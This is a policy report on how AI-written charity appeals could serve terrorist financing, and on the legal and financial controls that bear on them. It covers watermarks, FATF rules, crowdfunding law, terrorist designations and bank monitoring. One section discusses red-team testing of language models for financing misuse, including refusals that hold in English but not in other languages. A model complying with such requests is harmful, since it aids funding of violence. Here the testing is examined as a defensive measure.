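Blazakis recommends that developers mark AI-generated content so that platforms can recognise it and trace coordinated campaigns. One method is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels of an image or in a model's choice of words. Another is a cryptographic signature, which lets others verify where a file came from. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, credits Google DeepMind with "strong watermark protection".

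Watermarks would be most useful for images. A platform that finds one in a campaign's supposed photograph of a bombed hospital has good reason to investigate. The same check could expose AI-generated pictures of grateful beneficiaries, but it would not catch a fake charity that used a real photograph of someone else's relief work.

Watermarks on text would reveal much less. In the flood example, all 10,000 appeals would carry the same watermark, so it could not separate the ten extremists from anyone else. Many lawful non-profits use AI, so its use is a poor sign of wrongdoing. Short appeals also contain too few words for a reliable statistical pattern, and people who run open-weight models may produce text with no watermark. If platforms turned every watermark into a public label, honest charities could lose support too, as the Facebook experiment with labelled pictures suggests.

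### Regular testing for financing misuse

Blazakis also wants regulators to require regular tests of whether people can misuse language models for financing, like the stress tests banks undergo. Developers' current tests cover the subject unevenly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, lists extremism as a category of prohibited content, according to Heath. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions extremism among the scenarios in which testers tried to provoke misuse. Neither company defines the term, and Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar passage.

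Heath found that none of the three companies' frameworks for managing severe risks treats terrorism as a separate category. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three have signed, also omits it from its list of systemic risks. According to Hadley, American government agreements to test models before release concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Heath wants terrorism added as a risk of its own. He has an interest in the recommendation because he runs a company that works on this kind of testing, but the gap he describes is real.

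A framework designed for catastrophes would still be poorly suited to extremist financing. A developer can withhold a model that helps people make biological weapons, but withholding every model that can write a charity appeal would mean withholding every useful language model.

Regular tests could show whether a new version of a model had become more likely to answer openly terrorist requests about money, or whether it refused them in English but complied in another language. The tests would need to include honest relief appeals, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. No test of a single reply could catch the ten extremists in the flood example, since writing the appeal is the right response to the information the model has been given. In a more demanding test of the whole service, testers could set up accounts with suspicious histories, use them to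 request ordinary appeals and see whether the developer's monitoring connected the two.

### Sharing warnings

Technology companies already share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known terrorist images and videos through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. Members use its hash database to find copies. Heath points out that AI-generated media can evade this system. A newly generated picture has a new fingerprint, and a false relief appeal may contain nothing that anyone would have added to the database.

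Heath therefore proposes that AI developers, platforms and governments also share patterns of misuse, with analysts checking each report before passing it on. Blazakis would include financial intelligence units and create a standard form for reporting suspected AI-enabled financial crime. At present, financial bodies' plans barely overlap with those of the technology industry. FATF's list of those who should share data leaves out AI developers. GIFCT (2025) reported that the 178 participants in its working groups came from civil society, governments and technology companies, with no separate category for banks.

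Sharing is the only one of these remedies that could connect an appeal with its recipient. If a platform had already removed a campaign run by one of the 109 flagged users, and a bank had reported the same person's transfers, investigators would have good reason to start with that account. But unless the developer waited for a second warning before identifying anyone, it would also have given the authorities the names of the other 108 users for asking a chatbot about flood relief. Blazakis acknowledges that developers have to balance security against privacy and free expression. An extremist with a clean record would still escape notice, and the AI developer would have nothing to share about one who wrote the appeal on a home computer.

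## What do terrorist-financing rules require, and whom do they leave out?

A bank that suspects terrorist financing must report it, while an AI developer can usually choose whether to do so. The bank's duty comes from a series of rules that starts with the UN Security Council and extends to staff at bank branches and money-transfer shops. Governments designed these rules for companies that hold or move money, so the rules leave out most of the companies that help a fundraiser write, publish or spread an appeal.

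### International rules and national duties

In 1999 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1267, which ordered states to freeze the Taliban's funds. Later resolutions extended the freeze to al-Qaida and Islamic State. A Council committee keeps a list of people and groups associated with those two organisations, and every UN member must freeze their assets and stop others from paying them. A neo-Nazi group with no link to either organisation would not qualify for the list, even if it murdered hundreds of people.

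UN Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires every state to criminalise terrorist financing and freeze the assets of people who commit or assist terrorist acts. It doesn't define terrorism or list the people it covers, so each government decides whose assets to freeze. In 2019, Resolution 2462 required states to criminalise paying a terrorist organisation for any purpose, even if nobody can link the money to a particular attack.

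Governments don't have to adopt each other's terrorist lists. The UN's counter-terrorism directorate, CTED, describes states as "sovereign" in deciding whether to freeze the assets of people another country or region has designated. A bank in Brazil might therefore treat a group on Canada's list like any other customer.

FATF turns these obligations into 40 Recommendations. Countries should criminalise terrorist financing, freeze listed people's assets without delay, and make banks, money-transfer firms and cryptocurrency exchanges check customers, keep records and report suspicions. FATF enforces the Recommendations, which are not a treaty, by sending experts to evaluate each country and by publishing a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. A grey-listed country commits to an action plan with deadlines, and foreign banks may treat customers from that country as riskier until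 it completes the plan. At its June 2026 meeting, FATF (2026) added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia. It also changed its standard on asset freezes to exempt humanitarian aid, as the Security Council had already done.

Within a country, criminal law and asset freezes apply to everyone. A baker who knowingly sends money to a listed group breaks the law just as a bank would. But only businesses in sectors that the law names have to check customers and monitor transactions. Most of the gaps described below concern these duties.

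### The information that travels with a payment

Under FATF's Recommendation 16, a bank that sends money abroad must pass on information about the sender and the recipient. The receiving bank can then check the names against sanctions lists, and investigators can later trace the money from bank to bank. Countries may apply lighter rules to transfers of up to $1,000 or €1,000. Banks must still send names and account numbers with these transfers, but they need not verify them unless a transfer seems suspicious. FATF extended the requirement to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019.

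In June 2025 FATF revised the Recommendation to standardise the information on larger cross-border payments between individuals, including the sender's name, address and date of birth. It also added measures against fraud and error. Countries should make these changes by the end of 2030, according to *Latest Updates from the FATF* by Malta's financial intelligence unit, the FIAU. FATF then drafted guidance and consulted on it until 21 August 2026. It asked how banks should prevent misdirected payments, how the rules should apply to digital wallets and mobile money, how to avoid excluding people in poorer countries, and how to comply with privacy law.

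The extra information would help more with some kinds of fundraising than others. In the invented campaign of 100 people giving $40 each, every gift is below the threshold. If the organiser sends the $4,000 abroad in one transfer, the receiving bank will get the organiser's details but not the donors'. Card purchases of goods and services are exempt from most of the requirement, so the rules would add little to the record of a fan buying DLive's lemons through an app store.

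The new anti-fraud measures could be more useful against AI-assisted scams. A victim who thinks they are paying a law firm may stop if the bank warns them that the account belongs to an unknown individual. A donor to a false charity might get the same warning, but not if the organiser has registered a company in the charity's name.

### Platforms that carry the appeal

Social media, messaging apps and streaming sites are not a regulated sector under FATF's standards, and therefore not under most national laws. In June 2026, FATF explained that a platform might still have a bank's duties, depending on what it does with money. If it only provides the interface through which a licensed payment company serves users, the duties fall mainly on the payment company. If the platform itself holds, transfers or exchanges users' money, or "materially influences" such services, it may count as a financial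 institution or a cryptocurrency business and have to follow the same rules.

When a user posts bank details, the rules don't cover the platform because it never handles the payment. The duties fall on the bank that holds the account. The result is similar when a tip button opens an outside payment service, although FATF says the platform may have some secondary obligations if it controls, influences or benefits from that service. A platform is most likely to be fully regulated if it sells its own currency, keeps users' balances and pays creators in ordinary money, as DLive did.

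Some messaging apps offer two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. In one, a company holds the coins, much as an exchange does for its customers. In the other, the user keeps the secret key and the app's owner may supply only the software, and a regulator would have trouble showing that the owner controls anyone's money. A fundraiser could use both through what looks like the same app.

Under FATF's test, a company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a social network. But FATF does not specify how large a share of the tips a platform must take, or how much control it must have, before its influence becomes "material", so two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same app. FATF recommends more work on which functions its standards cover.

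Fewer than 30% of the jurisdictions that contributed to FATF's study cover these platforms' financing risks in their national risk assessments, and 38% of those that do rated the risk as moderate. FATF asks countries to concentrate their efforts where the risk is greatest, but a government that has never examined a risk has little basis for deciding how many supervisors or investigators to assign to it. Governments without such an assessment may still act, since police can investigate a fundraiser on Telegram without a national assessment of the platform.

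An unregulated platform also can't keep its records from a criminal investigation. FATF's Recommendation 31 calls for powers to compel any person or company to hand over evidence, which would include posts, payment links and a chatbot's stored conversations. Unlike a bank, however, the platform doesn't have to look for suspicious payments and can wait until the police bring a court order.

### Crowdfunding sites

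A crowdfunding site is better placed than a bank to detect a false charity because it can see the appeal, the organiser and the donations together. Whether it is legally required to look for terrorist financing depends on the country.

Canada regulates crowdfunding sites most clearly. In February 2022, during protests by truck drivers against Covid-19 restrictions, the government used emergency powers to bring the sites under its anti-money-laundering law, and it made the change permanent in April. The sites must register with Fintrac, identify customers and report suspicious transactions, as money-transfer firms do. Most of Khalilullah Yousuf's fundraising predates the new rules, so his case is a poor test of them.

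The European Union will follow on 10 July 2027, when Regulation 2024/1624 begins to apply. Earlier EU crowdfunding law dealt with loans and investments and left donation sites to national governments, whose rules varied. The new regulation covers "crowdfunding intermediaries", including websites that match donors with people raising money for a cause or event. These intermediaries will have to check customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions.

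Britain's financial regulator supervises sites that arrange loans and investments, but a site that only hosts appeals for donations does not need the regulator's authorisation. If the site handles the payments itself, it may need a licence as a payment company. Otherwise the regulated firm is the site's payment processor, which may know the organiser's name without having read the appeal.

American rules have no separate category for donation sites. A site that accepts money from one person and passes it to another may count as a money transmitter, which has to register with FinCEN and report suspicious activity. But the definition has exceptions, including one for some payment processors, so whether a site is covered depends on how it arranges its payments. Sites that use an outside processor to handle the money have a good argument that these duties belong to the processor.

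For the false charity that raises $4,000, these differences mainly determine who is responsible for comparing its appeal with its payments. In Canada, and from 2027 in the EU, the crowdfunding site is responsible. In Britain and the United States, nobody may be, although the site still commits a crime if it knowingly helps a terrorist group. The Canadian and European approach is better suited to false appeals, but it doesn't cover a fundraiser who avoids crowdfunding sites and posts payment details directly.

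### Countries that rarely convict anyone

A country can have the right laws and still fail to enforce them. In July 2025, FATF reported that 69% of the jurisdictions it and its regional partners had assessed had "major or structural deficiencies" in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing. These deficiencies weaken the whole system because the other duties are meant to produce evidence for police and prosecutors, and a bank's report has no effect on a fundraiser if they don't use it.

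The 69% comes from evaluations spread over about a decade, so some countries may have improved since theirs. It also gives every country equal weight, however many terrorist financiers it has. A small state with no convictions may have had no cases, although evaluators are supposed to consider its level of risk.

Recent FATF decisions suggest that the problem continues. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Terrorist Financing Developments You Shouldn't Miss from FATF* (2026) says that Iraq joined the grey list partly because it needs to show more effective investigations and prosecutions, and Bosnia and Herzegovina because it has to investigate more actively and clarify how its terrorist-financing offence applies. The company also expected FATF's evaluation to criticise Canada for bringing too few terrorist-financing prosecutions. Canada has some of the clearest rules on crowdfunding but had only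 three terrorist-financing convictions by the time Yousuf pleaded guilty.

Grey-listing may not produce lasting change. Algeria was removed from the list in June for the third time, and Insight Threat Intelligence asks whether FATF's recommendations are effective if a country can keep returning to it. Countries may return partly because FATF raises its standards over time.

### What designation changes

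Terrorist financing is much easier to prosecute when a government has designated the group receiving the money. In May 2025 a US court sentenced Mohammed Azharuddin Chhipa, from Virginia, to more than 30 years in prison. He had raised money on social media, travelled hundreds of miles to collect some of it by hand, and sent over $185,000 in cryptocurrency for the benefit of Islamic State members in Syria, according to the Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Terrorist Financing Risk Assessment* (2026). The money supported fighters and also helped women escape from prison camps. American law makes it a crime to knowingly give a designated foreign terrorist organisation money for any purpose, so prosecutors didn't need to connect each payment to an attack.

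If Chhipa had raised the same amount for an American neo-Nazi group, prosecutors would have needed to prove more. The United States can designate only foreign organisations as terrorist in this way. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but has no list of domestic terrorist groups, and supporting such a group is not a crime in itself. Prosecutors can charge someone who pays for a particular bombing or murder, whoever commits it, but giving money for a domestic group's rent or website is normally legal.

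One reason for the difference is the US constitution's protection of speech and association. A domestic list would let an administration make it a crime to donate to an American political organisation, even one that had never been to court. But without a list, a bank has no official names to look for, so it has to judge each domestic group for itself or wait until somebody commits a crime.

Far-right movements benefit most from these limits. They don't qualify for the UN's list, few countries have designated them, and the countries that have done so often chose different groups. In 2025 FATF cited inconsistent designations as one reason investigators struggle to trace money behind racially and politically motivated attacks. Canada lists the Proud Boys but the United States does not, so if supporters in Toronto and Ohio each send the group $25 for printing, only the one in Toronto is likely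 to have committed a crime. Britain has banned several neo-Nazi groups, beginning with National Action in 2016, and the United States has sanctioned a few that are based abroad or have members there.

Governments can also extend designation well beyond its usual targets. By December 2025 the Trump administration had designated 15 drug cartels and other criminal organisations from the Western Hemisphere as foreign terrorist organisations. The Treasury says this lets the government combine its sanctions, police work and other resources against very violent groups. The designations also turn some ordinary drug money into terrorist financing, even though most of the people handling it are motivated by profit, so banks' terrorism specialists now have far more to look for.

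Officials can influence what banks report without designating anyone, by issuing alerts. After FinCEN published an advisory about Hamas in 2023, American firms filed 642 suspicious activity reports containing the advisory's key term. The reports show that firms were paying attention, but they don't establish that 642 payments went to Hamas. Officials can also withdraw alerts. FinCEN had published warning signs for the financing of violence by Israeli extremist settlers in the West Bank, and its records show that it withdrew the July 2024 version on 29 January 2025, nine days after the change of president.

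### The US memorandum on domestic terrorism

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), a memorandum known as NSPM-7 and published in full in the Federal Register. It attributes recent political violence to organised campaigns and orders the FBI-led terrorism task forces to investigate the people and institutions that fund these campaigns. It says those responsible often describe themselves as anti-fascist, and lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among their common motives.

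The memorandum directs the Treasury to trace the money behind domestic terrorism and political violence and to give banks guidance on filing suspicious activity reports, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). It also gives the tax authority a role. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), noted that the memorandum directs prosecutors towards terrorism laws that the government has traditionally used against international threats.

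The administration argues that the government should respond to political killings before the next one happens, and that violent movements can hide behind respectable organisations. The memorandum cites two attempts to assassinate Trump and a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers. In July 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that charities' good reputation makes them attractive to people moving money for political terrorists, according to VOA's *Cutting off the Financial Lifeblood of Political Terrorists* (2026). He also promised to respect Americans' freedom of speech and association. By then the government had designated four far-left groups, which it describes as antifa, as foreign terrorist organisations.

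Critics think the memorandum treats opposition as a sign of terrorism. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Shamsi (2025) called it "chilling" in *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* and pointed out that Trump's separate order naming antifa a "domestic terrorist organization" used a category that does not exist in law. An article from The Conversation, published in Techdirt's *Trump Admin's Campaign Against 'Radical Left Terrorism'* (2026), described the memorandum as the legal instrument driving a wave of prosecutions of left-wing protesters and stressed that Congress had never approved it. The headline of Talking Points Memo's *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump's NSPM-7* (2026) shows that opposition to the memorandum isn't confined to the left.

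A presidential memorandum can't create a crime or a list of banned domestic groups. This one tells the task forces to investigate funders who aid criminal conduct, which was already illegal. But its wording on money laundering and foreign influence is looser, and covers support for organisations whose activities "support or encourage" domestic terrorism. A donor to a protest group could have trouble predicting whether officials will think the group's slogans encourage violence.

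The emphasis on funders also fits poorly with the government's own evidence. In March 2026 the Treasury's risk assessment described a significant threat from individual extremists with domestic grievances who carry out "lone, self-funded attacks". Tracing donations to political organisations would do little about these attackers, because someone who buys a rifle with their wages has no funder. The two documents don't contradict each other outright, since some organised groups do have funders.

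The guidance to banks may matter more than the prosecutions. A prosecutor has to prove a case in court, but a bank can file a report on suspicion alone, and the customer normally never finds out. If the official warning signs resemble the political views in the memorandum, banks could report many lawful donors to the government. Most donors would have less to fear if the warning signs were limited to signs of violence, such as payments for weapons.

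### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Britain has a list of banned groups that can include domestic ones, and its ban on Palestine Action is an important recent test of it. Palestine Action damages the property of companies that it links to Israel's armed forces. Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, banned it under the Terrorism Act 2000 in July 2025. Since then, collecting money for the group has been terrorist financing even if the money is for leaflets, because the Act treats anything done for a banned group's benefit as done for the purposes of terrorism.

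Palestine Action's co-founder, Huda Ammori, challenged the group's ban, and three High Court judges ruled in February 2026 that it was unlawful. In June, five Court of Appeal judges reversed that decision. Ammori appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in early November and reserved its judgment on 5 November, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

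Ammori's lawyers argue that the ban punishes a protest movement for a small part of what it does. Officials had assessed only three of its 385 actions over five years as meeting the Act's definition of terrorism. The ban has also affected many people who never damaged anything. The court heard that police had arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban began. On the first day of the hearing, police arrested 27 more outside the court on suspicion of showing support for a banned group.

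The Home Office replies that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody intends to hurt anyone. The Court of Appeal accepted that the ban on Palestine Action was proportionate. According to The UK News' *Britain court upholds ban on Palestine Action as terrorist group*, the Lady Chief Justice, Sue Carr, said that calling the group non-violent was not a "sustainable proposition" and that the group "openly promotes unlawful violence that amounts to terrorism". Jewish organisations disagree about the group. Two told the Supreme Court that its activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, while another, the Jewish Bloc, said that describing the group as a threat to Jews confused opposition to Israel with antisemitism.

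The three actions' share of the 385 matters less than how serious they were and whether the group wanted more of them. Few people would object to banning a group that had carried out hundreds of harmless protests and one bombing. The stronger objection is that ordinary criminal law already covers break-ins and damage, while a ban also makes it a crime to donate to the group's legal costs. The legal commentator Green concluded in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that the Court of Appeal had matched an already broad law with broad powers for ministers.

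A payment's legal status can change quickly. In this case, giving money for leaflets was lawful in June 2025, became a serious crime a few weeks later, and could become lawful again if the Supreme Court quashes the ban. Payment companies have to follow the list as it stands, and any that kept serving the group's supporters after the ban would have risked prosecution. Refusing to serve them a year earlier would have been a political judgement.

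### Which rules cover appeals made with AI?

The main offence already covers fundraising done with AI. The 1999 Convention applies to anyone who collects money for terrorism "by any means, directly or indirectly". An organiser who has a chatbot write the appeal is as guilty as one who writes it by hand with the same intention. Fraud law covers an invented charity whether the pictures of its work are photographs or AI images, and an asset freeze applies to a listed group's money however the group obtained it.

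European law also covers the appeal itself. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, platforms must remove such content within an hour of an official order. The definition includes material that asks people to take part in a terrorist group's activities, for example by funding them, whether a person or a model wrote it. But an authority must first recognise the appeal as terrorist, which is easy if it names Islamic State but very hard if it seems to ask only for humanitarian aid, such as blankets.

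The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-made material in a way that software can detect, and requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. These rules would rarely matter in a terrorist-financing case. Someone already risking prison is unlikely to add an honest label, and the duty to disclose AI-written text does not cover text that a person has reviewed and takes responsibility for.

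If a user raises money for terrorists with an AI-written charity appeal, the AI's developer is unlikely to be guilty of terrorist financing, since it neither knew nor intended that the money would go to them. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of platforms in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), unanimously rejecting a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by hosting and recommending the group's content. A developer would be in a weaker position if it knew a customer was raising money for a listed group and kept serving them. US sanctions are stricter, and a company can face a civil penalty even for unknowingly serving a listed person.

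AI agents that act with little supervision could create harder cases. An organiser who tells an agent to raise money for a banned group clearly intends to fund it. But if someone tells an agent to support flood victims and it sends the donations to a front for a banned group, nobody may have intended the crime. Sanctions penalties might still apply, but the Convention's offence would not. Legislators could make people liable for supervising an agent carelessly, but this might also punish honest charities deceived by a false partner.

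Most countries would need new laws to give AI developers the duties of a bank. Writing an appeal is not a financial service, so a chatbot falls outside FATF's test, although an agent that held or transferred customers' money might meet it. Britain already goes further than most. Under section 19 of the Terrorism Act, anyone whose work leads them to suspect terrorist fundraising must tell the police, even if their employer is not a regulated firm. An employee of a London AI company who read a flagged conversation and suspected its author of such fundraising would have to report it, but the section doesn't require the company to monitor conversations.

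A duty to monitor would be much harder to justify. In the flood example, software flagged 109 accounts, and about 100 of them belonged to honest people. If a developer could be fined for missing one of the nine extremists but not for reporting an innocent user, it would have a strong incentive to report all 109. Banks face the same incentive, but they can see the payments. A narrower law could let developers share a specific, reviewed suspicion with banks and financial intelligence units without breaching privacy rules. The United States already protects financial firms that share suspicions of terrorist financing with each other, but not companies that only provide a chatbot.

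## Can banks and payment companies spot small donations in time?

Banks mostly search for suspicious donations after the money has moved. They can stop a payment to someone on a sanctions list, but a $40 gift to an unlisted fundraiser looks like any other $40 payment, and the fundraiser may have spent it before anyone investigates. The value of a late report depends on what the money was for. A report filed three weeks after a donation won't prevent a knife attack planned for the following day, but it could still help the police break up a network that collects money for months, as one did in France.

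### From an alert to an investigation

Suppose the organiser of the false charity, which raised $4,000 from 100 people, has an account at a large bank. The bank's software compared the organiser's name with sanctions lists when the organiser opened the account, and it repeats the comparison as the lists change. It also checks the names on outgoing payments and can hold a payment before it leaves. Because people spell the same name in different ways, the software accepts near matches, and staff then use a date of birth or an address to rule out namesakes. RUSI's *Social Media and Terrorist Financing* (2019) pointed out that companies can apply sanctions more efficiently when governments publish more detail about the people they list. Screening finds nothing on this organiser, who isn't on any list, and it would find nothing on most far-right fundraisers either.

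Transaction monitoring can catch people who are not on a list. Dutch banks check transactions after they happen, according to *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a guide from the Dutch banking association (NVB). Software compares an account's payments with what the customer told the bank to expect, their past behaviour and patterns from earlier cases. A student's account that suddenly receives 100 small gifts and sends the total abroad might set off an alert. If a crowdfunding site had collected the gifts and paid them out together, the bank would see one deposit of about $4,000, which could be wages.

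An analyst then checks the customer's file and earlier payments, and may search online for the charity or ask the customer to explain. Many alerts end here because the payment has an ordinary explanation. If the analyst is still suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report and must not tell the customer. The National Crime Agency, which houses Britain's financial intelligence unit, stresses that these are not crime reports and don't replace reporting a crime to the police.

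The financial intelligence unit compares the report with others and decides which investigators should receive it. They may already have the missing evidence, such as a number from a captured phone that matches the organiser's. If they don't, the report stays in a database in case the name comes up again.

### How many reports concern terrorism

Britain's financial intelligence unit received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025. It passed 1,101 of them, about one in 790, to counter-terrorism police, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Banks with a full licence supplied 41% of the 1,101 and cryptocurrency exchanges 5%. IT and software companies supplied none, and filed only 46 reports about any kind of crime through the main reporting system.

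Private individuals can also file reports. They sent 477 through the main system, and 20 of those, or about one in 24, went to counter-terrorism police, compared with about one in 1,130 reports from fully licensed banks. Banks report mostly money laundering, so the comparison does not show who is better at recognising terrorist financing. But someone who reports a relative or colleague may know what that person believes, which a bank rarely does.

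The share in the United States seems to be even smaller. Money services businesses, which include money-transfer firms, filed 924 reports about terrorist financing in 2024, and the Department of the Treasury says this was half the total. American firms therefore filed roughly 1,850 such reports, or about one in every 2,500 of all their suspicious activity reports. The British and American shares aren't directly comparable, because the British one counts reports that officials passed to specialist police, while the American one counts reports that firms linked to terrorism.

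According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that fiscal year, and 636 of them named 279 people whom the FBI was investigating for international terrorism. Only 15.1% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations had a link to one of these reports or to the routine reports that firms file on cash transactions above $10,000, compared with 38.8% of its complex financial crime investigations. The FBI's separate programme for crime groups that the government has designated as terrorist, such as drug cartels, had links to 1,166 suspicious activity reports, almost twice as many as the international terrorism programme.

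A report linked to an investigation may not have started it or helped solve the case. Banks didn't necessarily fail in the other 85% of terrorism investigations, since self-funded attackers give them little to report.

### How long it takes

American firms generally have 30 days to file a report after they detect something suspicious, though they should call the authorities immediately if it looks like terrorist financing. They may not detect it until weeks after the payment.

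British firms can act faster if they become suspicious before they carry out a payment. They can hold it and ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. The agency took an average of 2.8 days to decide requests about money laundering in 2024-25, according to *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by the legal regulator CILEx Regulation. That year, the authorities restrained £3.2 million through requests about terrorist financing and denied suspected criminals £382.6 million through requests about money laundering. The £3.2 million would pay for hundreds of plots like those in Oftedal's study, but the total doesn't show how much came from donations or whether any of it was meant for an attack.

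Banks can also move quickly when a victim complains. FinCEN runs a programme that asks its foreign counterparts to freeze money stolen through online fraud. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it in fiscal 2025, and the counterparts froze half. Victims tell the bank which payment to look at and why, but donors to a movement seldom do.

Reports seem to be more useful for building a case than for starting one. Of the investigations the US tax authority's criminal branch opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6% had a main suspect who already appeared in at least one financial report, but only 11.7% began with such a report. Those were mainly tax and money-laundering cases, so the percentages may not hold for terrorism. But the pattern fits one terrorism case the Treasury describes, in which a man sent about $13,000 to two couriers for a group in Syria, usually in payments of $1,000. The money-transfer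 companies' records documented the payments, but a $1,000 transfer to Türkiye is unremarkable unless somebody knows that the recipient is a courier.

The American and British governments both want firms to send fewer reports of little use. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* describes guidance from October 2025 meant to help American firms cut unnecessary filings. This would free analysts for more promising cases. It might also remove some records that investigators would have found later, when an informant gave them a name, and nobody can tell in advance which records those are.

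### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a country's banks hold 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people who finance terrorism. A monitoring system that catches 90% of the financiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 financiers and about 100,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be correct. An analyst who spent half an hour on each alert would come across a financier about once every 14 weeks, and would still have to distinguish that case from the false alarms. Reviewing all the alerts would occupy about 30 analysts for a year.

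If engineers cut the rate of false flags to 0.1%, the system would wrongly flag about 10,000 people, few enough for three analysts to review. The bank would save a lot of money, but fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

The odds improve much more if someone else narrows the search first. Suppose social media platforms refer 1,000 accounts whose owners have posted suspicious appeals, and ten of these owners are financiers. The original system, which wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers, would flag nine financiers and about ten innocent people, so about half its flags would be right. To do as well across all 10 million accounts, the bank could wrongly flag only one innocent customer in 100,000, instead of one in 100.

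| Accounts checked | Innocent customers wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| All 10 million | 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 1,000 referred by platforms | 1% | 9 | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 referred by platforms | 10% | 9 | 99 | 1 in 12 |

The last row assumes the system wrongly flags 10% of the 990 innocent people instead of 1%. This might happen because many of them probably caught the platforms' attention by raising money for a war zone, and their payments would look odd to a bank for the same reason. One alert in 12 would then be right, which is still about 90 times better than searching every account.

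Referrals also have drawbacks. The platforms in this example missed 90 of the 100 financiers, so a bank that checked only referred accounts would miss them too. The platforms would also have passed on the details of 990 people who had done nothing wrong. Even so, knowing why a customer is receiving money can help a bank more than improving its classifier, the part of the system that sorts accounts into suspicious and ordinary.

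### Can machine learning do better?

Traditional monitoring uses fixed rules. Andreescu, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that such rules often fail to keep up with new methods of money laundering and overwhelm compliance teams with false alerts. A machine-learning model learns its rules from data. In the most common approach, staff label past accounts as criminal or innocent, and the model learns which combinations of features separate the two groups.

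This approach needs many examples of both groups, but there are very few known terrorist financiers. In the imaginary country, the model would have at most 100 to learn from. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 99.999% of accounts, so a high accuracy score doesn't show that a model works. A bank should instead check how many financiers the model finds and how many innocent people it flags for each one.

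Andreescu and colleagues try to correct a similar imbalance in money-laundering data by generating artificial examples of the rare cases. One neural network produces the records, another classifies records as real or artificial, and the first uses the results to make its records more realistic. The technique is promising for money laundering, where banks have a fair number of real cases to imitate, but it could do harm where there are only a handful. If all the known financiers at a bank had sent money to Syria, most of the artificial ones would too, and the model might learn little except to flag Syrians.

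Good labels are hard to get even when the payments are public. *An AI Algorithm to Identify Illicit Actors in Financial Transaction Networks* (University of Virginia, 2025) explains that models for detecting criminals on cryptocurrency networks need well-labelled data, which is slow and expensive to produce. A bank may also never learn whether its suspicions were correct. If it reports a customer and hears nothing more, it can't safely label the account as criminal or innocent.

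Jessica Davis calls terrorist financing "a small data problem", according to *Terrorist Financing Detection* (2026), a post by Verafin, which sells detection software to banks. Transfers are often as small as $2,000 to $3,000, and the patterns vary from place to place. Davis has gathered 1,150 records, but they are spread over many countries, groups and payment methods. A bank's model would also need each account's full history, including routine payments such as groceries and rent, but news reports and indictments seldom contain it.

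Some researchers work around the shortage by using simulated payments, with ordinary fraud as a substitute for terrorist financing. A model can do very well on such a test and still be useless for finding donors, because fraudsters tend to empty an account as fast as they can, whereas a donor may give $40 once a month from a normal salary.

Other models need no labels because they look for payments that are unusual for a customer or a group of customers. They could detect a new method, but most unusual payments are innocent. After an earthquake, thousands of migrants may send money to the affected region for the first time, and a model built to find outliers could flag many of those payments.

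Esmé Bosma of the University of Amsterdam studied banks' experiments with automated monitoring. She found that banks had trouble formulating indicators of terrorist financing, so they were unsure what to feed into their systems, according to India Education Diary's *Combating terrorist financing challenges banks*. When they tried to make the monitoring more precise, they soon began profiling customers by ethnicity. This is partly because the sums are small. If the amount and timing of a payment reveal almost nothing, a model will rely on whatever is left, such as the customer's nationality or the other party's country.

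Machine learning can probably save banks a lot of work on financial crime in general. If it cut the false alerts in the example by 40%, the banks would need about 12 fewer analysts, but they would still have 60,000 false alerts and 90 true ones. The case for using it to find small terrorist donations is much weaker, and the lack of confirmed examples would make it hard for a bank to test whether its model worked.

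### Sharing information between platforms, banks and police

FATF urges platforms and financial firms to share data. It also wants governments to give them specific details of a case when asking for help, and platforms to share the suspicious trends they notice while enforcing their own rules. Several countries already have partnerships between banks and investigators, but most of these leave out the platforms.

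The United States has two information-sharing schemes. Under the first, known as section 314(a), investigators send financial firms the names of people or organisations they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and the firms search their records. In fiscal 2025, investigators made 1,065 requests covering 6,883 people or organisations, and received 64,259 positive responses. Only 58 of the requests concerned terrorism. A positive response means that a firm has dealt with the suspect. This isn't evidence of a crime, but it helps investigators decide where to look. Because investigators provide the names, banks don't have to identify suspects among millions of customers themselves.

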